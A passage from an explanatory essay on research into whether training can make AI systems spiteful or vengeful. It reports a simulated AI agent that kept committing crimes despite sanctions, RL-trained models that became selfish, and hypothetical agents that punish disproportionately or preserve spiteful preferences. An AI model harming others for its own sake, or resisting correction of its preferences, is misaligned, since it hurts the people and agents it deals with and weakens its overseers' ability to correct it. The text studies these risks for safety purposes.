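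The Center adds that spite might stop well-intentioned AI systems from forming alliances against dangerous ones, and that a spiteful system might cause harm for its own sake. It focuses on preferences because agents will generally try to preserve them, so a spiteful one could last. But it acknowledges that spite does not by definition increase the expected losses from conflict.

It proposes four ways in which training could produce spite. First, opponents may give way to a system they believe will accept heavy losses to hurt them, so training could favour spite as a form of commitment. Second, if developers keep only the highest-scoring agent in a group, lowering a rival's score helps an agent as much as raising its own. Third, a model trained on human behaviour may learn to retaliate as people do, even when it gains nothing. Fourth, a tendency may generalise badly. For example, agents might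 learn to threaten permanent punishment in games where everyone complies, and training would never correct the threat's severity because no agent ever carries it out.

There is some evidence that training in a narrow game can change behaviour elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative partner. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish when dividing money and in other tests of social preferences. But selfishness differs from spite, because a selfish player would not give up some of its own payoff to hurt someone without expecting a benefit.

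In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center said that it had investigated the more direct question of whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful, but had not yet published the work. In these games, one player's gain is always another's loss.

To make spite less likely, the Center suggests judging agents by their absolute scores instead of their rank, replacing zero-sum training games with other games that teach the same skills, and filtering out vengeful examples. It does not want to remove punishment, because others may exploit an AI system that never punishes, so developers would need to preserve punishment that deters bad behaviour while discouraging the wish to harm the offender. The Center recognises that well-intentioned systems might get worse deals if others saw them as less spiteful, but it expects the effect to be small because others will often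 know little about a system's preferences.

Deterrence also depends on the agent being punished. In one study from *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which simulates a society of AI agents, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It had been assigned a profile that involved creating conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a setback. Punishing such an agent again would do little to deter it, so a system that understood this and still accepted a loss to punish it would need another motive, such as deterring others who were watching.

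The size of a fine can help distinguish deterrence from a wish to harm. In the four-player example, a fine of 12 tokens was enough to cancel the gain from free riding. If a lone punisher removed 30, knowing that no free rider could escape detection, the larger fine would be hard to explain by deterrence alone. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center, Taylor calls a tendency to punish disproportionately "punitiveness" and proposes testing whether training a model to resist exploitation increases it.

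### Whether one game can show a preference

A choice in one game is weak evidence of a spiteful or vengeful preference. Taylor defines a system as preferring an outcome if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions that it believes will make that outcome more likely. A hundred fines under a single prompt cover only one context. The model may also have misunderstood the payoffs and not known that its fines harmed anyone, in which case they would not meet the definition's condition about belief. Taylor recommends checking whether rewording a test changes its result, whether different tests of the same property agree, and which test best predicts behaviour in new situations.

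One reply is that behaviour matters to the other party whatever its cause. An agent that loses 27 tokens to fines is no better off if the punisher misread the rules. For the same reason, someone deciding whether to let a model manage shared money can refuse based on its conduct alone.

This reply is convincing when the model will face much the same situation again, but weaker when conditions will change, because the motive affects what the model will do next. A clearer prompt may stop fines that come from misunderstanding, and a different role may stop those that come from imitation. A system that punishes to deter should stop when punishment can no longer change anyone's behavior, but a vengeful one may continue. The Center is concerned with powerful systems in conflicts that nobody can yet reproduce in a test. A punishment rate from a token game is weak evidence about how they will behave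 unless researchers know what produced it.
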